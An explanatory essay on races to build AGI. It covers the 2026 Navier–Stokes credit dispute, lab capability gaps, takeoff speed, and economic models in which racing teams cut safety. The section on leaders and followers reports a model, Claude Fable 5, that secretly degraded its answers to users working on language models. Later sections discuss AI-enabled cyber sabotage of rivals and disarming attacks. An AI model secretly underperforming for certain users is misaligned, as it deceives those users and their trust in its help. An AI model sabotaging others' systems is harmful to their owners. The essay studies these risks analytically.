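### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

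Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were using AI to work on the problem. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster dates their breakthrough to August 15. They had shown that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can blow up when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed this approach, and Buckmaster says almost nobody else was using it.

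On September 1, OpenAI heard a rumor that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company then tried a new internal model on all the open ones. About 100 agents found a blowup in the Euler equations without any outside force, and OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents solved it on September 5, about 88 hours after the effort began, by showing that a fluid can blow up under a smooth outside force. Verifying the proof in Lean, a program that checks every logical step, took another 17 hours.

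Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars". That is more than the prize, which OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim. The company said its purpose was to report on its models' progress. But prestige can also bring in money for an AI company, because a famous proof impresses customers, investors and recruits.

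Contrary to the rumor, Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem with an outside force, but not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI learned this only on September 6, when it contacted them about releasing the results together. They published their work the next night, and OpenAI's announcement followed 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), writing on the day of OpenAI's announcement, was impressed by the pair's work but regretted that they "had to release far earlier than planned".

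The two sides disagree about what happened on September 6. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster write up its Navier–Stokes proof by himself, and he refused. By his account, Bubeck asked him, "Why would you ruin your career?" when he said he would go public. Buckmaster also suspected that OpenAI had chosen to use an outside force after hearing about the pair's work. The two had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and he says he got no answer when he asked whether the model had trained on them. He said he wasn't accusing anyone, because he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data.

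Bubeck denies asking to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's work. In TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, he says the discussion was about a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he thought a competitor's employee shouldn't be an author of it. He apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career, which he says he made after Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press. His first message to Alpöge had offered the pair "all the academic accolades". Sam Altman backed Bubeck and said OpenAI had offered to let the pair publish first.

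OpenAI says that nobody there saw the pair's work before its release and that the proofs differ significantly. According to Scientific American, Bubeck told reporters that the model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means. But OpenAI says it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. The second team that Dasgupta and David describe can't prove to others that it worked independently, and with AI, the team itself may not know whether it did.

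The European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out that the strategy behind OpenAI's proof was close to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and a third mathematician, Fan Zheng. The people who had the idea, those who developed it and those who paid for the 10,000 agents could all claim some of the credit.

Buckmaster and Alpöge continued their work and, with heavy use of AI, proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force, as Tao (2026) reported on November 20 in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations. Tao considered the Euler paper readable but thought the Navier–Stokes paper still needed work before it was a proper, professionally written proof.

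This race helped produce an answer to a famous question within a week. Quality suffered mainly because the pair published before their write-ups were ready, though Lean kept the hurry from producing a false theorem. No equivalent program could check whether a hurried AGI is safe. Tao also warned after OpenAI's announcement that "even the rumor of someone working on a massive problem" could now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, which might lead mathematicians to stop sharing promising ideas.

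### Who would get the credit for AGI

People fought over the credit for the Millennium problem even though it had a precise official statement and a proof that a computer could check. With no agreed test for AGI, rival claims to it would be even harder to settle. An outside panel of experts could help, like the one Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed on, but competing labs would have to accept the same panel. Otherwise each lab has a reason to claim AGI before it has quite achieved it.

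A race can also end in an agreed tie. In *Science vs. Profit in Research*, Carraro, Pomè and Siniscalco drew lessons from the race between a public project and the company Celera to sequence the human genome. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000. If AI labs expected to share the credit this way, prestige would give them less reason to hurry.

Secrecy can deprive the first team of credit. In the early 1970s, mathematicians working for the British government invented public-key cryptography, which now protects much of the internet's traffic. The government kept their work secret until 1997. By then, American academics who had rediscovered the method and published it were famous for inventing it. A lab that secretly used its AGI to speed up its own research would risk losing credit in the same way.

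Announcing AGI would also help the lab's rivals. According to a history quoted in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, by the end of 1947 perhaps 25 organizations could have built a transistor just from knowing that it was possible. A lab that mainly wants power therefore has reason to keep AGI secret, but fame requires telling people, so prestige encourages disclosure more than any other part of the prize does.

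It is also unclear who would get the credit, since thousands of people work at the leading labs and AI does a growing share of the research. OpenAI listed the company itself as the author of its Navier–Stokes paper. Two months later, when Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, Tao called him the proof's human author. Prizes tend to go to a few individuals. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AI that predicts protein structures, although their main paper had more than thirty authors. If AGI follows this pattern, most of the fame will go to a few leaders, who also decide how fast their labs go. One engineer among 5,000 would gain less fame by hurrying, but would still benefit from having worked at the winning lab.

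Lasting fame needs people left to remember it, so it might seem to make a founder careful. The effect is surprisingly weak. Suppose a founder wants only to be remembered as the first to build AGI. Being careful gives the founder a 50 percent chance of winning, and hurrying gives 70 percent but adds a chance *q* that everyone dies. Hurrying then gives the better chance of lasting fame when

0.7 × (1 − *q*) > 0.5

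This holds for any *q* below about 29 percent, so a founder who cared only about historical credit would accept a one-in-four chance of human extinction for a better chance of getting that credit.

A catastrophe that left survivors could be worse for the founder's reputation, because the survivors would remember who caused it. But a founder can gain prestige long before the harm occurs. Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded gasoline and the refrigerants that later damaged the ozone layer, received some of American chemistry's highest honors and died in 1944, decades before most people knew what his inventions had done.

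## How much the second team gets, and how takeoff speed changes it

A team could keep the fame of building AGI first even if a rival caught up a week later. Its money and power would depend much more on how far behind the rival was, and for how long. In today's AI market, the second team usually catches up within months and can earn a great deal, but a fast takeoff could leave it with almost nothing.

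### What helps leaders and what helps followers

The lab with the best model can charge more for it and spend the money on chips and researchers for the next one. Investors are more eager to fund a leader. Customers also supply data. If a lab can see which of its coding agent's changes programmers keep, it can use that to train the next agent.

The leader can also use its best AI to speed up its own research before anyone else has it. Selling that AI gives away some of the advantage, because rivals' engineers can buy it. Anthropic tried to limit this when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*, a critical account of the release, the company at first secretly weakened the model's answers to people it detected working on language models. After a backlash, it agreed to tell users when it did this, but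 the model still didn't use its newest abilities to help AI researchers. Anthropic said the reason was safety, but the critic thought it was to hold back competitors, and compared the policy to Google barring people from using its search engine to research a rival one.

Published papers show followers which approaches are worth trying, and sometimes seeing a product work is enough. Followers can then skip many of the leader's failed experiments. Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and Thinking Machines in 2025. According to Epoch AI, a model that Thinking Machines released in July 2026 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 had eleven months earlier.

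A follower can train its model on answers from the leader's model, which is called distillation. It can also steal the leader's model. A trained model is a computer file, so a thief who copied it could get the result of months of work within hours, but would still need a lot of chips to run it. Some followers get chips illegally. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

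Customers have little reason to stay with the leader. Stewart summarizes research finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. The leader therefore has only a short time to charge extra for a new ability before followers sell it cheaply. Many buyers also don't need the best model. Kan and colleagues observe that for many tasks, Fable 5.2 already costs more than it is worth.

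### Whether pioneers keep their markets

Companies that enter a market first have done worse than people once thought. Early studies found that these pioneers usually kept a large share of the market, but those studies left out companies that had failed and relied on the survivors to say who had come first. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) used historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and the pioneers' average market share was about 10 percent. Chux disposable diapers, for example, had been on sale since the 1930s, decades before Pampers, which many people think was the pioneer.

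The most successful companies in Golder and Tellis's data were those that led the market once it began to grow quickly. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. This is encouraging for a runner-up, but their success took time, and the first AGI might design its own successors while a second team is catching up.

Anthropic was a follower. It released Claude about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its revenue has since grown to tens of billions of dollars a year. Now other companies are following Anthropic. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had produced Anthropic's growth. By contrast, they thought nobody had made economically valuable use of DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a stir in January 2025.

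The followers' market share looks larger when measured by use than by revenue. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (short chunks of text) a day. That was twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March, though OpenAI's figure is older and leaves out ChatGPT. Open models cost much less to use, so 40 trillion tokens bring in far less for Fireworks than they would for OpenAI.

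Investors value Anthropic and OpenAI at similar amounts. They would do this if they expected second place to pay nearly as well as first, but also if they expected the winner to take everything and thought each company was equally likely to win.

### How large the gaps were in late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one scale. The record that Claude Fable 5.2 set in November was 174, as Bogaart and colleagues reported. OpenAI's best model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, had 169. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so we can turn the five-point gap into time:

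(174 − 169) ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*). About a week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had nearly caught up with Fable 5.2. They were the top two models on the index when Hong tested them.

OpenAI must have had GPT-6.2 Astra almost ready when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, since it can't have done four months of research in a week. The four-month gap was therefore largely due to when the two companies chose to release their models. A lab's real lead depends on what its rivals have but haven't yet released, which outsiders rarely know.

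The index is also imprecise. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval for the earlier Claude Fable 5 ran from about 159 to 166, a range wider than the five-point gap. Epoch's scores also change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166, three points below the figure Epoch reported in late October. Converting the gap to months also depends on the pace of progress. Before reasoning models arrived, the best score rose by 6 points a year, and at that pace a five-point gap would have been ten months. Fable 5.2 scored about six points above the recent trend, so progress may have sped up, which would make the gap shorter than four months.

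On the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026) called it "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He used AGI to mean AI as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He expected OpenAI and Google to release competing models soon. If both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had met that standard, Anthropic would have been the only company with AGI for about a week.

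A company can stay slightly ahead for a long time. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models set a new record among reasoning models, about one every seven or eight weeks. OpenAI made ten of them. Google took the record twice in 2025, but OpenAI won it back after 16 days the first time and 23 days the second. Anthropic then took it with Claude Fable 5.

The table uses Epoch's data to compare the best model each company had released by mid-August 2026. The last column converts the gap in points into months, at 14 points a year.

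| Company | Best score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | 161.7 | 1 |
| Moonshot (China) | 157.3 | 4 |
| Google | 157.1 | 5 |
| Alibaba (China) | 156.4 | 5 |
| xAI | 156.2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 155.2 | 6 |
| Meta | 155.2 | 6 |

The gaps among the last six companies are well within the margin of error. Even so, Moonshot was level with Google and no further behind than xAI or Meta. Release dates give about the same lag for Moonshot. Its Kimi K3 came out in July with a score that OpenAI had first passed in March, a little over four months earlier. Google caught up the most in the following weeks. By late October, according to Mantell and Stewart, its Gemini 4 Argon was three points behind the leaders, or about two and a half months.

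Followers can be further behind on particular skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models using a version of the index that covers only cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160. OpenAI's models had scored 157 in March and 162 in April, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. But by October the best closed models had reached 171, 11 points ahead of GLM-5.3. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

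### Why takeoff could make a short lead decisive

Under these conditions, a runner-up a few months behind can still do well. Shulman and Armstrong argued in 2011 that a lead of a few months could be decisive in an intelligence explosion. In their scenario, a state gains sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years and uses it to do research much faster. It may go through many generations of technology before its rivals start their own takeoffs.

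Shulman and Armstrong didn't expect a lead of one generation of weapons to be decisive. They thought a gap of many generations was much more likely to let the leader safely disarm its rivals, including nuclear powers. They took the first five nuclear powers, which tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, as evidence that long gaps are possible. The second, the Soviet Union, had help from spies in the American project, and the third, Britain, had been a partner in it.

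Suppose the first team is four months ahead when it automates AI research. If its research then runs ten times faster, it makes 40 months of ordinary progress by the time the second team reaches the same point. If automation only doubles its speed, it makes eight months of ordinary progress.

At 14 points a year, a team 40 months behind would trail by about 47 points on Epoch's index. That is nearly the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 with a score of 126. A team eight months behind would trail by only about nine points, roughly the difference between the best models of November 2025 and June 2026. If the lead were a week, even research at ten times the normal speed would put the first team ten weeks ahead, or less than three points.

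We can use a simple model to estimate how the prize might be split. Suppose capability grows exponentially once a team enters takeoff, doubling every *d* months, and that both teams grow at the same rate. If the first team starts *t* months earlier, it stays 2^(*t*/*d*) times as capable as the second. Suppose also that the two teams divide the prize in proportion to their capability. The first team's share would then be:

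| Capability doubles every | First team's share with a four-month lead | First team's share with a one-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 56% | 50% |
| 4 months | 67% | 51% |
| 1 month | 94% | 54% |
| 1 week | over 99.9% | 67% |

The same four-month lead can therefore produce a nearly even split or a winner-take-all contest, depending on takeoff speed. Real prizes may not follow capability this closely. For example, the leader might get everything once it is three times as capable, or courts might protect the runner-up's business however far behind it falls.

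A faster takeoff makes hurrying more attractive by widening the gap between first and second place. If the prize is worth 100 and capability doubles once a year, a four-month lead gives the first team 56 and the second 44, a gap of 12. If capability doubles every month, the same lead gives a gap of 88. Teams would then accept about seven times as much danger for the same improvement in their odds of finishing first. Expecting a fast takeoff therefore gives them more reason to race, whether or not one happens.

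A fast takeoff also gives the second team a reason to hurry even if it can't win, because its share depends on how far behind it finishes. With monthly doubling, cutting the leader's head start from four months to a week would raise the second team's share from 6 percent to 46 percent.

All of this assumes that the winner can control its AI for long enough to benefit from it.

### Chips, factories and experiments

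AI research involves waiting as well as thinking. Suppose a new model takes nine months of planning and programming, plus three months of waiting for experiments and training runs. If AI does the planning and programming a hundred times faster, the whole job still takes a little over three months instead of twelve, so progress is about four times as fast. A four-month lead would then be worth about 16 months of ordinary progress instead of 400. AI might shorten the waiting too, for example by designing smaller experiments, but a hundredfold speedup would require shortening it a great deal.

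Training times make it harder still to turn a short lead into many generations of models. If each successor takes three to six months to train, as is common today, a team with a four-month lead would have time for one new generation at most. It could do better by improving a model without retraining it, such as by giving it better software tools or letting it learn new skills as it works.

More chips would help, but the leader can't get them immediately. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the AI computing capacity that companies add each quarter doubles about every nine months. That is very quick for heavy industry but slow compared with a takeoff in which capability doubles every month. A rival with more chips could also overtake a leader with better ideas. This favors American companies over Chinese ones, because about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United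 States since 2022 and only about 10 percent to China. It gives American companies less of an advantage over one another.

Turning better AI into military power takes even more physical work. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon imagines an AGI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. Somebody would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of small decisions about how to use the drones. The people involved would want different things and withhold some of what they knew. Fearon argues that greater intelligence doesn't remove these obstacles.

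His argument is convincing for drones but less so for cyberattacks, which don't need factories. The leader might break into its rivals' computers and damage their training runs while it is still ahead, and this may be the quickest way to make a short lead permanent.

### Theft and sabotage

Followers can also carry out cyberattacks. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. A lab with a large lead would have to protect its secrets from rivals whose hacking tools were only months behind its own. One successful theft could wipe out most of the lead, though the thief would still need enough chips to use what it had stolen.

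A state that expects to lose might do more than steal. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might act against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI work before the lead became permanent. In Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe AGI can do, so even a mistaken fear of a disarming attack could lead to war. He adds that threatening retaliation is a poor way to prevent cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination aimed at AGI projects, because the victim may not know who was responsible.

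So a lead big enough to dominate rivals would also frighten them. A leader could try to hide its lead, but that is difficult for a company that needs customers and investors.

### Nuclear deterrence

Shulman and Armstrong thought a big enough lead might let one power disarm its nuclear rivals. Fearon thinks this is very unlikely, even with AI far beyond human ability. A country with nuclear weapons is safe from invasion if enough of them would survive a first strike to destroy some of the attacker's cities. North Korea has a tiny economy and only 7 percent as many people as the United States, but Fearon argues that its weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

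To take away that protection, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon at once. Fearon points out that an enormous number of things would have to go right the first time, because nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. The defender could also take simple precautions, such as disconnecting its command systems from outside networks or choosing its response by flipping a coin, which no AI could predict. If the attacker built a perfect missile defense, the defender could smuggle small bombs into its cities. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the defender's leaders.

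None of the three, Fearon, Shulman or Armstrong, expects a single generation of better technology to be enough. They disagree about whether many generations would be, and nobody can test that because the technology doesn't exist. But Fearon's examples show that the attacker would need to solve several very different problems at about the same time, which makes a four-month lead look short.

Deterrence protects only the countries that have nuclear weapons. It might save China from an American government with AGI, but it wouldn't help OpenAI against Anthropic. It also doesn't protect anyone's standard of living. North Korea is safe from invasion but very poor, so a nuclear state that came second might keep its independence and little else.

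### One dominant winner or several lasting ones

People who expect one dominant winner think the leader will grow faster than its technology spreads. They expect the leader to use its AI to build better AI, pull further ahead, and then stop its rivals or outgrow them. Shulman and Armstrong describe how this could happen, but only if the speedup is large and the technology spreads slowly enough for the gap to last.

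People who expect several winners usually point to how close the race is. They also expect diminishing returns, with each improvement harder to find than the last, so the leader would slow down first and the others would gain on it. If one team began to pull away, the rest could combine against it.

The success of such an alliance would depend on the speed of takeoff. Suppose the leader is four months ahead of three equal rivals. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable as each rival, but the three together are stronger than it is. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as capable as each rival and more than five times as capable as all three combined. The rivals would also have to trust one another enough to join forces in time. Elon Musk and OpenAI's other founders had all wanted to keep Google from winning, but they couldn't agree on who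 should be in charge.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the prize would have several winners. The leading American companies are weeks or a few months apart. A week's lead would be decisive only if capability doubled within days, and training a new model currently takes months. But this evidence comes from before takeoff. A lab might find a faster way to improve its AI and keep the method secret, and its public releases wouldn't reveal how far ahead it was.

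### What a team would have to lead in

Bauschard objects that people who warn about losing the lead in AI rarely define it. He was responding to Dario Amodei's argument that democracies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because China could otherwise "militarily dominate" them. Bauschard accepts that the United States needs to keep up with China, but he asks which abilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it will last. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI working in more of its factories. Either country could also have the better model in September and fall behind in October.

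He thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. A few points on an index might make no difference, but China would have a serious advantage, wherever it ranked overall, if it could disable American weapons with cyberattacks that American systems couldn't detect.

Different rankings put different models first. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee found it led on mathematics, with a score of 170, but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167. In late November, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall but thought it was bad at software engineering.

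The takeoff argument is a partial answer to Bauschard. A team wouldn't need to lead in everything, because a lead in automating AI research could produce the other leads later. Kan and colleagues include AI's ability to improve itself among the eleven fields they test. Since software engineering is a large part of AI research, the company with the best overall score in November may not have been the best placed for a takeoff.

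## How a prize for being first leads teams to cut safety

Whether a team gains by hurrying depends partly on how much more first prize is worth than second. Long before anyone modeled a race to AGI, economists showed that the gap between prizes also affects how hard people work for a promotion.

### Effort follows the gap between the prizes

When a company promotes a vice-president to president, it may triple that person's salary overnight, although their skills have not tripled. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) explained the raise as a prize meant to make all the vice-presidents work harder in the hope of winning it.

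In their simplest contest, two equally able workers each decide how much effort to make. A worker's output is effort plus luck. Whoever produces more gets the first prize, *A*, and the other gets the second prize, *B*, however close the result. Each worker keeps adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it is likely to bring in:

marginal cost of effort = *g* × (*A* − *B*)

Here *g* is how much a little extra effort raises the chance of winning. It is large when the result depends mostly on effort and small when it depends mostly on luck.

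If the marginal cost of effort rises in proportion to effort, prizes of 100 for first place and 40 for second produce the same effort as prizes of 1,060 and 1,000, because the gap is 60 either way. Raising the second prize from 40 to 70 would halve the gap and therefore the effort.

The size of the prizes still affects who competes. Many more people would enter a contest that paid 1,060 for first place and 1,000 for second than one that paid 100 and 40. A generous second prize could therefore make each AI lab hurry less while drawing more labs into the race.

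An employer can choose the gap in pay between first and second place. If the gap is too wide, people work harder than their output is worth, and another employer can attract them with a narrower gap. Lazear and Rosen show that this competition between employers leads to an efficient amount of effort. Nobody chooses the gap between first and second place in the race to AGI, so there is no similar reason to expect the labs' effort to be efficient.

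### Close rivals and clear leaders

Patent races are closer to the AI case because the contestants are companies trying to invent something first. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modeled identical companies that each pay for a chance at an invention, where the first to succeed gets the whole reward. As more companies join, each spends less, but the invention arrives sooner because more of them are trying. Too many companies enter, and each spends more than would be best for society.

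Nobody can pull ahead in Loury's race, since past research doesn't improve a company's chances. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, models races in which companies can build a lead. In one version, two companies must complete a fixed number of steps to get a patent. In each period a company can rest, take one step, or sprint two steps at more than twice the cost, and it learns of its rival's move only afterward. If the two are level and close enough to the finish, both sprint. If one is at least two steps behind, it gives up, and the leader slows to one step per period, which costs less per step.

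A leader only one step ahead can't relax, because its rival might sprint and catch up. Suppose the patent is worth 100, a sprint costs 10, and the leader is one step from the finish. In equilibrium, the leader sprints four times out of five. If the patent were worth 200, it would sprint nine times out of ten. But once the leader is two steps ahead, a bigger prize doesn't make it sprint more often.

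The leading AI labs look more like the companies that sprint, because they are only weeks or a few months apart. But a lab that got well ahead might not be able to slow down as the leader in a patent race does. The follower in a patent race gives up because second place pays nothing, while the second-best AI lab earns billions of dollars and so has a strong reason to keep going.

### How a race between AI teams uses up safety

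None of these contests involves danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds it by letting teams trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability, which depends on factors such as its talent and money, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

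The payoffs are:

| | Winning team | Every other team |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is safe | 1 | 1 − *e* |
| The AI causes a disaster | 0 | 0 |

The letter *e* stands for enmity, which measures how bad a team considers a rival's success. At 0, the rival's success is as good as the team's own, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, which means that a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The paper adds that the disaster needn't be the end of humanity and could be an accident that leads governments to ban the technology, leaving every company with nothing.

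Enmity is the gap between first and second place, *A* − *B*, as a share of what the winner would lose in a disaster. Despite the name, it doesn't require hatred. A lab that would go bankrupt in second place has an enmity close to 1 even if its founders like their rivals.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If both choose full safety, the stronger team wins and gets 1, and the weaker team gets 0.5. But if the weaker team cut its safety to just under 0.8, it would overtake its rival and have nearly an 80 percent chance of getting 1. The stronger team therefore has to cut its safety too.

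To see how far, call the stronger team's safety *s*. The weaker team can overtake by choosing just under *s* − 0.2, which is also about what winning would then be worth to it. Staying second is worth 0.5*s*. Overtaking pays whenever

*s* − 0.2 > 0.5*s*

or whenever *s* is above 0.4. So the stronger team cuts its safety to 0.4, where its rival no longer gains by undercutting it. For other numbers, the rule is

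winner's safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1.

The stronger team still wins, but there is now a 60 percent chance of disaster. The stronger team's expected payoff is 0.4 and the weaker team's is 0.2, compared with 1 and 0.5 if there were no risk of disaster. Doubling enmity to 1, or halving the lead to 0.1, would raise the chance of disaster to 80 percent. If enmity were 0.2, the stronger team could be completely safe and still win.

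### What makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the average danger by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Because safety only runs from 0 to 1, µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is 10, the most skilled team usually wins whatever the others do, so a team gains little by cutting safety. When µ is close to 0, the team that takes the most risk wins, and every team abandons safety altogether.

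The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas, depending on what the teams know.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

The table shows that danger rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as skill becomes more important. The percentages themselves aren't forecasts, because nobody knows the real value of µ or how to measure a unit of safety. Li Gan's model of competing labs, by contrast, uses numbers calibrated to the industry.

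The effect of extra teams is easiest to see when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If there are *n* teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly, by ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *es* more than losing. But in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut makes disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

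*es*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins the race. That happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five, so each team cuts safety more when there are five.

The one exception is that extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

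### Why knowing more can be worse

In every row of the table, the race is safest when the teams know nothing. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind doesn't know whether it needs to cut safety to win. If it does cut safety, it might add risk to a race it would have won anyway.

Learning about rivals' capabilities can make teams more or less careful. Suppose µ is 2, enmity is 1, and two strong teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own capability, the winner's safety is 0.95, because strong teams expect to win even if they are careful. If they learn how close they are, the winner's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 5 to 90 percent. With capabilities of 1.0 and 0.1, the stronger team takes more care when it discovers its large lead, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 10 percent. At these values of µ and enmity, the harm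 outweighs the benefit on average, so the chance of disaster is 42 percent when teams know each other's capabilities and 33 percent when they know only their own. When both enmity and µ are low, the benefit can be larger.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams knew almost nothing about how they compared with their rivals, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Labs in 2026 can compare their released models on dozens of benchmarks, but they still have to guess what their rivals are keeping back.

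Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, questioned the assumption that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so a team that is slightly behind may still finish first. They made the leader's chance of winning

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

where *d* is its lead in score and *m* is what they call decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 percent if it is 6, and 98 percent if it is 20.

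In the model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by more. Letting rivals see each other's capability adds danger only when decisiveness (*m*) is high, which in the main illustration, with enmity at 0.9, means above 6. When luck matters more, two teams that know they are close gain little from each cut, so they quickly go back to being careful. Teams that know only their own capability respond more slowly.

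Whether labs should reveal how capable their systems are may therefore depend on how they reach AGI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, and low when inventors must search widely for an idea that works. Openness between rivals could be dangerous if AGI comes from building larger versions of today's models, but could make the race safer if AGI needs an unexpected discovery.

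Learning that a rival is far ahead can make a race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models countries that can use a technology before they know how to limit its risks. In the model, if the rivalry is moderate, the country that is behind waits unless it catches up. But a longer lead makes a race between bitter enemies more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the work.

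Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, everyone could see that the two superpowers were close, and the United States hurried to launch its own within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. The United States rushed to close a supposed missile gap after Soviet leaders boasted of a huge arsenal without showing it, but by 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Most countries without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are, and they have signed a treaty instead of trying to catch up.

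The cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to illustrate it, so they aren't a test of it. The missile race fits only loosely, because much of the danger came from having more missiles, not from building them carelessly.

The atomic bomb is a closer match, since its builders had a safety question to settle. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could predict fairly well when they would have a bomb. They spent heavily on it and eventually went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to rising decisiveness. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have made it hurry anyway.

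### Which teams would enter

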